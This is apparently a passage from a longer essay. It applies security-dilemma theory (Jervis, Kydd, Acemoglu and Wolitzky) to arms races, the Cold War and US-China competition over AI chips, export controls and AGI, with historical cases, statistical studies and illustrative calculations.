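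The second variable affects what a rival can learn from the weapons a state buys. If a fortress looks different from a bomber, a security seeker can protect itself and show its aims with the same purchase. Jervis combined the two variables to describe four possible worlds:

| | Defensive arms look like offensive ones | Defensive arms look different |
|---|---|---|
| Attack has the advantage | States can hardly protect themselves without threatening others, and restraint is dangerous | A security seeker can show its aims by choosing defensive arms, but it pays more to be safe |
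| Defence has the advantage | Build-ups alarm others only a little, so races tend to die down | A security seeker can be safe and show its aims at the same time |

Countries in the top-left world have an incentive to take offensive action to make themselves safer, according to *jervis cooperation under the security dilemma*, a set of class notes on adambrown.info. Limits on weapons would help most there, but a state that keeps to a limit while its rival cheats could lose a war. In the bottom-right world, states seeking security have little need for a treaty. Arms control might do most for relations between such states in the other two worlds, where they can risk holding back or can show their aims through the weapons they buy.

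It is often hard to say which world two states are in. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. On this view, only the German navy was an offensive force. But Germany had colonies and trade that the British navy could cut off, so it had reason to disagree.

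Owning an offensive weapon also does not prove that a state is greedy. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* lists several reasons why a security seeker might buy one. It may have promised to defend distant allies, or expect to have to retake territory that it loses at the start of a war. It may also think that the threat of a counterattack will deter an invasion, or face conditions in which attack has a very large advantage. A security seeker with many allies therefore finds it harder to prove that it wants only safety.

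A safe, defensive posture does not change a greedy state's aims either. After 1918, Britain and France expected defence to keep its advantage over offence, so they adopted a relaxed military posture that posed little danger to Germany. Jervis wrote that if Germany had been content, both sides could easily have felt secure behind their fortifications. But Germany was not content, and it put its money and attention into finding a way past them. Such restraint at least makes a greedy state easier to recognise, because the state can no longer plausibly claim that it arms out of fear.

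### When the rival misreads restraint

So far, each state has seen correctly whether the other held back. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also studied a version of their one-round game that lasts many rounds, with the states taking turns to move first. In this version, a state sometimes mistakes restraint for arming, but never the reverse.

Suppose A and B are both security seekers, each has trust of 0.7, and a state has a 5 per cent chance of misreading restraint. A holds back in the first round, but B thinks it sees a build-up. A security seeker would very rarely give that impression, so B's trust falls to about 0.10 and it arms. When B moves first in the next round, A sees it arm. A cannot tell whether B is greedy, B misread A earlier, or A is misreading B now, and its trust falls to about 0.19. With the payoffs used for the two advisers (l at 1 and g at 0.5), a state that moves first needs trust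 of about 0.53 to hold back, so A arms too.

From then on, neither state learns anything new, because each expects the other to arm in reply, greedy or not. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this a conflict trap, and in their model it lasts forever. One mistake is enough to start it, however rare mistakes are. If the chance of misreading restraint is 1 per cent, the trap is less likely to start, but a mistake then lowers B's trust to 0.02 instead of 0.10.

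The result is different when both sides know what B thought it saw, because A can then excuse B's arming as an honest mistake and keep holding back until B sees its restraint correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that in this case two security seekers who start with enough trust eventually settle into peace. The trap arises because A does not know about B's mistake. This is a reason to value the meetings and commissions that come with an arms agreement, where each side can say what it believes the other has done. A better satellite picture does not help in the same way if the side that has it keeps it to itself.

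Better monitoring on its own may do little. In another version of the model, each government acts only on the other side's latest move, like new officials who inherit a conflict without knowing how it began. After enough rounds, they realise that a single old mistake could have started it and try holding back again, so conflict comes in cycles. Better monitoring makes mistakes rarer, but officials are then slower to suspect one and hold back.

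With the numbers above and a 5 per cent chance of misreading restraint, two security seekers make a fresh start every 13 rounds, and at least one arms in about 29 per cent of all rounds. If better monitoring cuts the chance of a mistake to 1 per cent, they make a fresh start only every 58 rounds, but at least one still arms in about 25 per cent of rounds. However rare mistakes become, this share does not fall much below 23 per cent. If trust also rises from 0.7 to 0.9, it drops to about 6 per cent. These percentages depend on the invented numbers, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove for this version that conflict persists as mistakes become very rare unless mistrust vanishes too.

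Kydd had expected tragic spirals between security seekers to account for only a small share of conflicts, especially as information improved. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this holds for a single encounter but not for a long relationship in which governments forget how a quarrel began. Their result relies on another strong assumption, that each state cares only about the present round. A leader who looked further ahead might risk holding back once more to find out whether the hostility was a mistake. They mention Nelson Mandela, who made a gesture in 1995 that was hard to misread. He reassured white South Africans by wearing the jersey of the national rugby team, which people had associated with apartheid.

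### Signals from domestic policy

Political scientists have recently extended the theory of reassurance to domestic policy. The result of cutting missiles depends heavily on whether a state's rival does the same, while the result of freeing political prisoners depends mostly on the state's own politics. A security seeker that wants a domestic reform for its own sake can therefore carry it out without trusting its rival.

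In the reassurance game, this removes the upper limit on the size of the first step. Suppose a reform benefits a security seeker whatever its rival does, but leaves a greedy state worse off by an amount c. The greedy state will imitate only if c is less than 2t, the most it can expect to gain from the deception. When trust is 0.1, a loss of 0.2 is enough to deter it. Two states that deeply distrust each other may therefore still be able to signal through domestic reform when they can find no safe military signal.

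Many domestic policies have nothing to do with foreign aims, and even the relevant ones are an uncertain guide. If 60 per cent of security seekers would free their political prisoners, but 30 per cent of greedy states would too, the reform should raise a rival's trust from 0.10 to only 0.18. That small increase is still useful because, if both sides take such steps, the range of stakes for a later military signal widens from 0.20–0.25 to 0.36–0.57, which governments have a better chance of hitting. Domestic reforms may also reach leaders who pay little attention to missile counts, if Yarhi-Milo is right that leaders notice vivid evidence.

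Domestic repression can also be such a signal. In 1958 President Nasser suppressed Egypt's Communists, and American officials, who had recently compared him to Hitler, began to repair relations with him. They were reassured by the evidence that he would not side with Moscow. The same policy could have alarmed the Soviet Union, so a government with several rivals may be unable to reassure one through its domestic policy without worrying another.

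Domestic signals are also hard to negotiate. If Washington offered a rival a favourable treaty in return for freeing its prisoners, a greedy government would have a new reason to free them. Washington would therefore learn less about the rival's aims than if the rival had freed them unprompted.

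## What history and statistics show about the two models

Historians, unlike the players in Yoder and Haynes's experiment, have to infer what a government wanted from what it did and wrote, and much of that evidence fits both models. The most useful evidence shows how rivals responded to restraint, whether build-ups came before or after political hostility, and what leaders said privately about their aims.

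In a spiral, rivals should usually respond to each other's restraint with restraint, arming should come before much of the hostility, and private records should show that leaders feared attack and would have accepted the status quo. Where the deterrence model applies, at least one rival should ignore or exploit restraint, and its records should show that it wanted more than safety and had its aims before its build-up began.

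### Whether rivals return restraint

In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Goldstein and Freeman studied how the United States, the Soviet Union and China responded to one another. They used events data, which are news reports of governments' actions toward each other, scored from hostile to cooperative. With a long series of these scores, researchers can test whether one country became more cooperative after another did, by more than its own recent conduct would predict.

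Goldstein and Freeman found in data from 1948 to 1989 that the three countries practised reciprocity and that it was effective. Relations had improved in recent decades in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back". In further work from 1991, they described the countries' conduct as a fairly stable mix of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine.

An example with invented numbers shows why the mix matters. Suppose that B's cooperation each month equals 70 per cent of its own cooperation the month before, plus 20 per cent of A's cooperation this month. If A makes a gesture worth 10 and then stops, B's cooperation rises by 2 and then gradually falls back. If A keeps cooperating at that level, B's cooperation eventually rises by almost 7. A government that tries restraint only briefly may wrongly conclude that its rival does not respond.

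These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that the Soviet Union ignored or exploited every friendly act, but they do not show that it was a security seeker. A greedy state can also return small favours, as it does in Kydd's reassurance game when little is at stake. The scores cover speeches, visits and agreements as well as military moves, so Gray could be right that the Soviet Union ran its missile programmes on its own timetable, even if its diplomats returned American courtesies. An average over four decades may also hide large differences between Stalin's government and Gorbachev's.

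*Reciprocity, Bullying, and International Cooperation* (Goldstein and Pevehouse 1997), a study of the Bosnian war, calls the opposite of reciprocity "inverse response", or bullying. A bully becomes more hostile when the other side cooperates and more cooperative when the other side gets tough, as the deterrence model expects a greedy state to do. Seven years after *Three-Way Street*, the paper still described the empirical understanding of reciprocity as weak.

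### Arms races and war

Other researchers asked whether disputes are more likely to end in war when an arms race comes first. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 disputes between great powers. He estimated how fast each side had been arming beforehand and multiplied the two rates, so that the result would be high only if both were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 23 (82 per cent) ended in war. Of the other 71, only three (4 per cent) did.

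Paul Diehl, another political scientist, could not reproduce this result. In his 1983 reanalysis of major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970, three of the 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars (25 per cent), compared with ten of the other 74 (about 14 per cent). With so few cases, chance could easily explain the gap. Ten of the 13 wars did not follow a mutual build-up.

Much of the difference came from how the two men counted cases. Wallace split the world wars into pairs of states and treated each pair as a separate case, even when a state joined a war already under way, as the Soviet Union did against Japan in 1945. A war between two alliances of three states each can produce nine pairs, so the two world wars supplied most of his evidence. His index could probably also give a high score when only one side was arming quickly. He did not publish the index values, so others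 could not check them. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, wrote that later analysis had cast very serious doubt on the link he reported.

In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) tested different measures of arms races on different lists of disputes and found a positive and significant link every time. With Diehl's index and a longer list of 257 disputes, 14 of the 53 that followed an arms race became wars (26 per cent), compared with 17 of the other 204 (8 per cent). If races and wars were unrelated and the disputes were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000. The disputes are not fully independent, since the same rivals appear repeatedly, but removing the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference.

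Newer data on 2,324 confrontations between rivals show a similar gap. War followed in 21 per cent of confrontations that came after a mutual build-up and in 8 per cent of the others, though the measure of build-ups is still provisional. Of the 200 confrontations that became wars, 180 had no mutual build-up before them. Even if build-ups caused the other 20 wars, preventing those build-ups would have prevented only a tenth of the wars.

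The results also depend on how long a researcher waits before calling a race peaceful. Sample found that in many of the races both Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful, the two countries fought each other within five years. Samuel Huntington's 1958 list of arms races that did not end in war, which Downs and colleagues reproduce, includes the race between Britain and Germany from 1898 to 1912, although they were at war two years later. The list also includes the race between the United States and Japan from 1916 to 1922, which did not fight each other until 1941.

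### Why the correlation fits both models

On balance, war seems to be more common after arms races. In the spiral model, this is because races help to cause wars. In the deterrence model, an expansionist state's aims can cause both the race and the war, which would produce the same correlation.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 disputes involve a greedy state. Of these, 70 per cent follow an arms race and 40 per cent end in war. Of the other 800, 10 per cent follow a race and 5 per cent end in war. In both groups, the race makes no difference to the chance of war. A researcher would still find 60 wars among the 220 disputes that followed a race, or 27 per cent, and 60 among the other 780, or 8 per cent. This is very close to Sample's result, but a treaty that prevented every race would not prevent any wars.

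A correlation of this kind is spurious. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) called for tests of whether the actual link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. Finding no correlation would not settle the question either. If build-ups deter greedy states but provoke frightened ones, the two effects could cancel out and produce a result like Diehl's.

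Knowing whether the arms or the hostility came first would help, but these researchers started with states that were already in a dispute, many of which had probably been hostile for years. The order of events can also mislead. A state that plans to attack may arm quietly before it makes any demands, so its build-up would come before the open quarrel even though its aims had caused both.

A steady exchange of threats also does not prove that the spiral model applies. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) gave the example of the United States and Japan, whose conflict grew throughout the 1930s until the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. He thought these moves mostly revealed a conflict that already existed, because Japan would rather risk defeat than give up dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than allow that dominance. He also described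 a dispute between two historians about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet argued that Britain and France had inflated a trivial quarrel into a war that neither wanted. Geoffrey Blainey replied that they had been fighting over mastery of North America from the start, and had begun with small moves only because each expected to win easily.

### The misfit of 1914 and 1939

People often illustrate the spiral model with the First World War and the deterrence model with the Second. Jervis warned in his 1991 article that neither war closely fits its model.

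Under the deterrence model, a firm and credible threat made in time should have stopped Hitler. Jervis thought only war could have stopped him. If Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought earlier, while the balance of forces favoured them. If Hitler had understood how determined they were, he might have found a way to fight on better terms for Germany. On this view, Britain and France still had reason to be strong in the 1930s, but to win the war rather than prevent it.

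The spiral model requires states to exaggerate each other's hostility. Jervis thought that judgements of intentions before 1914 may have been broadly accurate, and that correcting any errors might not have prevented the war. Germany's power, restlessness and paranoia made it dangerous to Britain even if it did not want to dominate Europe. German leaders also believed their position would worsen with time, which gave them a reason to fight soon. Jervis suspected they would have gone to war even if they had known that Britain would join France and Russia.

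Misperception still mattered in 1914, but the most important mistake may have been about how long the war would last. Jervis thought the governments might well have held back if they had known it would last four years. A limit on battleships would not have corrected that mistake.

### Soviet and American motives in the archives

Few scholars did more than Jervis to make the security dilemma a standard idea. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls being stunned to realise that Jervis did not think the dilemma had caused the Cold War. Jervis reached this conclusion in his 2001 article, after scholars had gained access to many Soviet records. He reasoned that behaviour alone rarely shows whether two states are in a security dilemma, because if it did, the states would notice and try to escape.

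If the Cold War had been a security dilemma, each side would have seen its own conduct as defending the status quo, and fear of being exploited would have been the main obstacle to a settlement. Stalin does not fit this description well. He took opportunities to expand in northern Iran, Turkey and Korea. He approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, apparently because he was convinced that the United States would not resist, which is the kind of mistake the deterrence model predicts. His 1945 correspondence with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, portrays the Americans and British as enemies who understood only firmness. He also needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home. Jervis found it hard to see what could have made Stalin feel secure, short of an American withdrawal from Western Europe and Soviet influence over the foreign policy of much of the continent.

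Stalin's successors had more hope of lasting peace, but they did not accept the status quo either. When Khrushchev met Kennedy in Vienna in 1961, he insisted that communism would triumph through the will of the peoples, and he rejected the idea that it should stay in the countries that already had it. This did not mean military conquest, and Jervis noted that no serious plans for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe had been found in the archives. But Soviet leaders expected communism to spread and thought it their duty to help.

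The United States, by contrast, would gladly have frozen the status quo. Its leaders did not believe this was possible, so they tried to reduce Soviet influence wherever they could. Jervis wrote that it was "fear that motivated the United States to seek gains". He concluded that the root of the conflict was at best a clash of social systems, in which the two sides could not both be secure.

Jervis made a partial exception for weapons. After the mid-1960s, when both sides could retaliate after any nuclear attack, he thought that their leaders feared inferiority and did not seek superiority for political leverage. In his view, acquiring more arms then created conflict of its own. The Soviet army in Europe had a similar effect. Moscow probably never seriously considered an unprovoked invasion after 1950, but it organised its forces for attack, and Western governments had to assume the worst.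 A more defensive posture would have made both sides safer. If he is right, arms control could have removed some of the hostility in these years, but not its root cause.

Even when documents are available, a motive can look offensive or defensive depending on how far back one traces it. Khrushchev's missiles in Cuba seem defensive if he sent them to protect Cuba and the Soviet Union, but offensive if he wanted to put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin. Yet he probably cared about Berlin mainly because he wanted to shore up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, which were largely defensive aims. Jervis thought that the superpowers might have avoided the crisis if they had understood each other better, since their most important goals in this case were compatible.

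The records also have gaps in the evidence that matters most for the spiral model. Soviet assessments of the Western threat are often vague, so it is hard to tell how frightened Soviet leaders were. And Soviet archives cannot refute the "revisionist" historians who believe that the United States was the expansionist power, because their claims are about American motives.

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd argued that Moscow had not deserved trust, and that Cold War suspicions were therefore mostly well founded. His conclusion is somewhat credible because his models had shown how two security seekers could become enemies without any bias. But it mainly concerns Western mistrust. The United States had a very large military advantage after 1945, and in Kydd's theory strong states are more likely to be expansionist. A Soviet leader who reasoned the same way would have had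 grounds to mistrust Washington, whatever Moscow's aims were.

In *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, Larson (1997) asked whether the superpowers had missed chances to regulate the arms race. She defined a missed opportunity as a case in which both sides would have preferred at least one available agreement to no agreement. Jervis could accept that such chances existed, especially on arms after the mid-1960s, and still deny that any of them would have ended the Cold War. He also pointed out that a full search for missed opportunities should consider whether a tougher policy would have brought a better outcome.

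### Kennedy's initiatives of 1963

Etzioni had argued, like Osgood, that unilateral steps could start to reverse the Cold War, and he later treated Kennedy's policy in 1963 as a test of the idea. In a speech that June, Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. In Etzioni's account, Khrushchev welcomed the speech and announced a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within two months, the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link and, with Britain, signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

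Events followed the order Osgood's plan predicts, but other things besides Kennedy's restraint may have contributed. The Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, and they had been discussing a test ban since 1958. A defender of deterrence could add that Kennedy had recently made Khrushchev retreat, so his restraint was unlikely to look like weakness.

The early steps also required little sacrifice from either side. The United States had completed a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, and the Soviet Union was coming to rely more on missiles than on bombers. A greedy state could have taken the same steps, so they were weak evidence of either side's aims. Both countries went on building missiles, and Kennedy's death in November ended the experiment before he could try more demanding steps.

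The episode qualifies one of Jervis's conclusions. He wrote that the available Soviet documents showed no sign that Moscow was willing to reciprocate any plausible American peace initiative, although he doubted that even complete records could settle the question. Moscow did reciprocate in 1963, at least on a small scale. His claim is more convincing if it refers to steps large enough to end the conflict, since he accepted that periodic détentes were possible without fundamental change in the Soviet Union.

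### Rival readings of the Cold War's end

Supporters of reassurance and supporters of firmness both cite the end of the Cold War as evidence. Those who favor reassurance point to Gorbachev's costly signals, including the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the decision to let Eastern European countries go their own way, both covered in Kydd's book. Those who favor firmness answer that Western pressure, Soviet domestic change or both had left Moscow ready to give in. In works that Jervis cites, Richard Pipes argued that the hard-liners had been right, while Raymond Garthoff found the causes almost entirely inside the Soviet Union.

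These readings conflict less than they seem to, because pressure and domestic change may explain why Moscow adopted a new policy, while reassurance explains why Western governments came to believe in it. Restraint probably helped produce détente in the late 1980s, but the government showing it had already changed its aims. Jervis stressed that Gorbachev had abandoned the idea of international politics as class struggle. Western pressure on Brezhnev had produced no such change, which suggests that the leader's own beliefs mattered too. A hard-liner can reply that the pressure was greater in the 1980s.

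## How the United States and China read each other's AI programmes

Jervis could judge Soviet motives in the Cold War because many Soviet records had been opened. American and Chinese records on artificial intelligence (AI) are closed, so observers must judge both governments by what they do and say in public. In the deterrence model, either country can be the greedy state. Many American officials see China that way, while Chinese officials often describe the United States as a power that wants to hold other countries back.

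### The earlier debate over military competition

This suspicion is older than the contest over AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2013), an American think tank, reported that the Chinese public and elite saw the Obama administration's turn towards Asia as a thinly veiled attempt to restrain or even encircle China. Their evidence included US Marines in Australia, closer security cooperation with Vietnam and India, and better American missile defences in East Asia. Many American officials thought China was bullying its neighbours.

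Liff and Ikenberry (2014), in *Racing toward Tragedy?*, tested how much of the region's military competition the security dilemma could explain. They found that it was an important contributor but the outcome was "not structurally determined". China's growing economy and military spending had fed the dilemma, as had real conflicts of interest, such as territorial disputes. Liff and Ikenberry thought governments could still manage the worst of the fear and suspicion.

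John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, was more pessimistic. In *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, published in The National Interest, he predicted that if China kept growing, it would try to dominate Asia as the United States dominates the Western Hemisphere, and that Washington would go to enormous lengths to stop it. His prediction concerned a later, much stronger China, so evidence that Beijing had modest aims when he wrote would not have changed his mind.

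Later writers have disagreed along similar lines. Tiong and Li (2023), in *The US-China Security Dilemma*, explain the recent rise in tension by the security dilemma. Security in Context's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington* treats the security dilemma's feedback loops as a possible immediate cause of war, but doubts that either government's intentions are really defensive. Johnston's *Racism and security dilemmas* examines how racial stereotypes, a source of mistrust unrelated to weapons, can make people wrongly certain that another group means harm.

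Others have extended the idea from weapons to technology. Lim and Ferguson, in *Conscious Decoupling*, wrote of a "technology security dilemma" when the first Trump administration was adding Chinese firms to its trade blacklist. Wang (2025), in *Data Flows Meet Great Power Politics*, applies the same reasoning to data. Governments fear that a rival could use its control over data flows for subversion, so when one tightens its data rules, the other may see the move as hostile and retaliate. Wang, who works at China Foreign Affairs University, treats neither country as the aggressor.

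### What would separate the two readings

For the conduct that matters most in the AI rivalry, the advance tests that Jervis recommended might look like this:

| Conduct | Would suggest fear | Would suggest expansionist aims |
|---|---|---|
| American controls on AI chips | Washington limits them to military risks and relaxes them when those risks fall | Washington tightens them to stay ahead in general, whatever China does |
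| China's chip and AI programmes | They speed up after American restrictions and slow down when these ease | Their goals are older than the restrictions, and the military systems suit conquest better than defence |
| Official language | Leaders express the same fears to their own officials as in public | Leaders reassure foreigners while telling their own officials to seek dominance |

### American controls on AI chips

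In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips for training and running AI models, and of equipment for making them. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* calls this the biggest shift in decades in US policy on technology exports to China. A year later, the United States tightened the rules to cover chips that Nvidia and other companies had designed to fall just below the limits.

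The official reason for the US restrictions on AI chips is protection. Barik's *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy* reports the US Commerce Department's argument that advanced AI could help develop sophisticated weapons and aid cyber-espionage. On this view, chips are like Van Evera's mountain pass, in that a rival who gains them can use them to take more.

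Chinese officials see American policy as containment. In March 2023 President Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. An earlier speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, is some evidence for that view. Three weeks before the first chip export controls, Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

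Sullivan's aim goes beyond denying China particular weapons, but it does not prove greed. A security seeker may also want a large lead if it feels safe only when well ahead. If both countries feel this way, they are in one of Jervis's deep security dilemmas.

The controls have also loosened at times, which one would not expect under a fixed plan of containment. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to meet American limits on exports to China. It reversed the decision three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). It then allowed sales of the more advanced H200. Reuters reports that the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, citing licensing data that a congressional committee released in November 2026.

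American restrictions may have frightened Beijing even though this easing did not reassure it, at least in 2025. When H20 sales resumed, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had said publicly that the idea was to sell enough chips to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. A frightened government would not want to depend on a supplier that had just cut it off and now spoke of addiction, but a government that sought dominance would also want its own chips. The sales were also weak as a costly signal, because even a greedy United States would have liked the revenue.

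In November 2026, less than two months after agreeing to an AI dialogue with China, the United States tightened its chip controls again. Chinese companies had been renting computing power in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. Under the new rule, foreign data centres need an American licence to receive certain chips if they rent Chinese-owned companies more computing power than the equivalent of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. That is a small fraction of what the leading American laboratories use to train a model.

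Some details of the rule fit protection better than containment. It exempts recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media. A government trying to weaken China's economy would have had little reason to spare them. But a low threshold affects many companies that have nothing to do with weapons. A source at a leading Chinese laboratory said that developers there now worry about an American ban on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

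Beijing may also give the restrictions more weight than the exemptions. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026) discusses Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, when she was speaker of the US House of Representatives. China responded by escalating its military manoeuvres. American leaders later noted that each side tended to read too much into the other's actions and too little into its restraint.

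Abbe suggests a cultural reason why the two governments might interpret the same measure differently. In experiments, people from East Asian cultures pay more attention to context and relationships, while Americans concentrate on the most prominent object. Japanese participants in one study reported 65 per cent more details about animated scenes than Americans did. An American official may therefore treat a chip rule, a tariff and an alliance as separate policies, while a Chinese official sees them as one campaign. However, describing animated scenes is very different from interpreting national security policy, and there is a simpler explanation for why Chinese officials would see a campaign: American officials often say they are competing with China in all these areas.

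### China's chips, investment and military AI

The most common objection to the controls is that they drive China to make its own chips. Beijing probably adopted this goal for other reasons, but American policy gave Chinese companies a reason to share it. Well before 2022, China had set up a state investment fund for the chip industry, in 2014, and announced its *Made in China 2025* plan, in 2015. Many Chinese companies still preferred American chips, which were better. They had much more reason to change after Washington cut off the telecommunications company ZTE in 2018 and restricted Huawei in 2019.

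The controls also make China's chip programme harder to interpret. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China is a security seeker. Without any restrictions, perhaps 50 per cent of security seekers in China's position would pay for a costly chip industry of their own, compared with 90 per cent of greedy states. Seeing China build one should then lower the official's estimate to 19 per cent. Once the United States has cut off the supply, almost any state would build its own chips, say 95 per cent of security seekers and 98 per cent of greedy states, so the estimate should fall only to about 29 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an American who cites the chip programme as proof of hostile aims has to rely mainly on what China did before the controls.

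China's ambitious goals for AI as a whole also predate the controls. In 2017 the government announced that it wanted China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A hawk can cite this as a bid for dominance, but China was behind, and many countries publish plans to lead in something. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at about $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. These figures leave out much of the Chinese state's spending, but even a large addition would leave China looking more like a country catching up.

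Military use is more worrying. China's armed forces have said since at least 2019 that war is becoming "intelligentized", and they are working on AI for drones, targeting and command. The United States is doing much the same, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four American AI companies. Abbe notes that Beijing treats security as closely tied to its economy and technology sector, while Americans tend to see the military as a separate instrument. American analysts may therefore take ordinary Chinese industrial policy for a hidden military programme. They will sometimes be right, because the Chinese government does encourage civilian firms to work with the armed forces.

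Whether these systems are for attack or defence depends largely on how one sees Taiwan. Beijing regards the island as Chinese territory, so its officials can describe preparations to take it as defence of the country. Taipei and Washington would regard a forced takeover as expansion. Two analysts could therefore agree on what China's drones are for and still disagree about whether China is greedy, because they disagree about what the status quo is. Their disagreement is partly about whether Beijing is entitled to Taiwan, which better intelligence cannot settle.

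### Official language

In July 2025 the two governments published their plans for AI within three days of each other. America's AI Action Plan begins by stating that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It calls for exporting American AI systems to allies, closing gaps in the controls on chip exports and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. China's Premier, Li Qiang, then presented a plan for global AI governance in Shanghai. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

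The Chinese proposals are weak evidence for the face-value reading of the documents, in which China is the security seeker and the United States is the greedy state. They require Beijing to give up very little. A country behind in chips gains from rules that spread access to technology, whatever its aims, and a greedy state would have a particular interest in sounding cooperative.

The American plan was also addressed to American companies and voters, and talk of winning a race is popular with both. This weakens the argument that the plan is better evidence because a greedy state has no reason to advertise its greed. The same administration approved hundreds of thousands of chips for China, its supposed rival in that race. Those approvals suggest that commercial gain mattered a good deal, and that "dominance" may have meant market share as much as power over China.

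Leaders' remarks to their own officials would be more informative. At a meeting of China's Politburo in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance in AI, stressed its practical applications and warned of unprecedented risks. His remarks are consistent with China trying to catch up out of fear, but the government published the account of the meeting, so foreigners were part of the audience.

### Whether China is racing to build AGI

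Some of the strongest claims about the rivalry concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If the first country to build AGI gained a decisive military advantage, even the trusting adviser in the game of trust might recommend a build-up.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), a paper on the rhetoric of an AI race, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge found little evidence that China was racing for AGI or superintelligence in the way that many Americans claimed. He warned that acting on this belief could start the race. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Selina Xu wrote in August 2025 that China was far less concerned with surpassing human abilities than with using the AI that already exists.

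Others think China is already racing. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American programme to build AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project. Jacob Helberg, one of its members, said China was "racing towards AGI". William Hannas and his colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue that Americans may overlook China's pursuit of AGI because much of it uses approaches other than large language models, such as AI that learns from the physical world.

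Chinese policy documents mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for AI adoption, including more than 70 per cent penetration of new AI devices and agents by 2027. But in 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI of the kind that already exists. Some company leaders are much clearer about their aims. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that its goal is AGI, and in 2025 the head of Alibaba described superintelligence as an ultimate goal. These companies' goals do not commit the Chinese government, and the same is true of OpenAI and the American government.

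It is harder to tell why the Chinese state seems not to be racing. It may not want to, or it may lack the chips. Liang said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. If the shortage is the reason, China's apparent restraint resembles an arms cut by a state that has run out of money, and it should not change how much anyone trusts China. The export controls would then prevent others from seeing whether China would hold back if it had the chips, which could settle the dispute. The shortage may also be less severe than it seems. According to Singh, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia chips that the United States bars from export to China.

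Beijing's discouragement of H20 chip purchases in 2025 is better evidence. A government that expected a decisive race to end within a few years would probably have bought every chip it could get. Beijing protected its own chipmakers instead, which suggests that it was planning for a long competition. This is evidence of how Beijing saw the technology more than how it saw the United States. A greedy government that doubted AGI would come soon would have done the same, and might start racing if it changed its mind.

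### Experiments with American and Chinese respondents

The spiral model predicts that people see their own country's actions as defensive but fail to realise how these actions look to the other side. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, tested this with parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. They found evidence of such thinking in both publics, especially among Chinese respondents.

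They also tested perspective-taking, a popular remedy in which people imagine the situation from the other side's point of view. It changed which policies respondents preferred, but often led them to favour escalation. According to the summary on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, perspective-taking can backfire when people perceive a threat to their own side's identity and goals.

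Such a response can be rational, because empathy reduces conflict only if what people discover is reassuring. An American who imagines Beijing's view may realise for the first time how much China distrusts the United States, and so expect it to arm, which is a reason for the United States to arm too. Someone else may conclude that the two countries want incompatible things.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, with 6,292 respondents in three waves, found that asking people to take another state's perspective modestly increased support for cooperation with China or India. The increase came entirely from people with weak party loyalties, and the issues were climate change and nuclear non-proliferation, which are less directly competitive than a military dispute. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a reanalysis of Chinese and American data that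 has not yet been peer reviewed, finds that perspective-taking reduces support for escalation.

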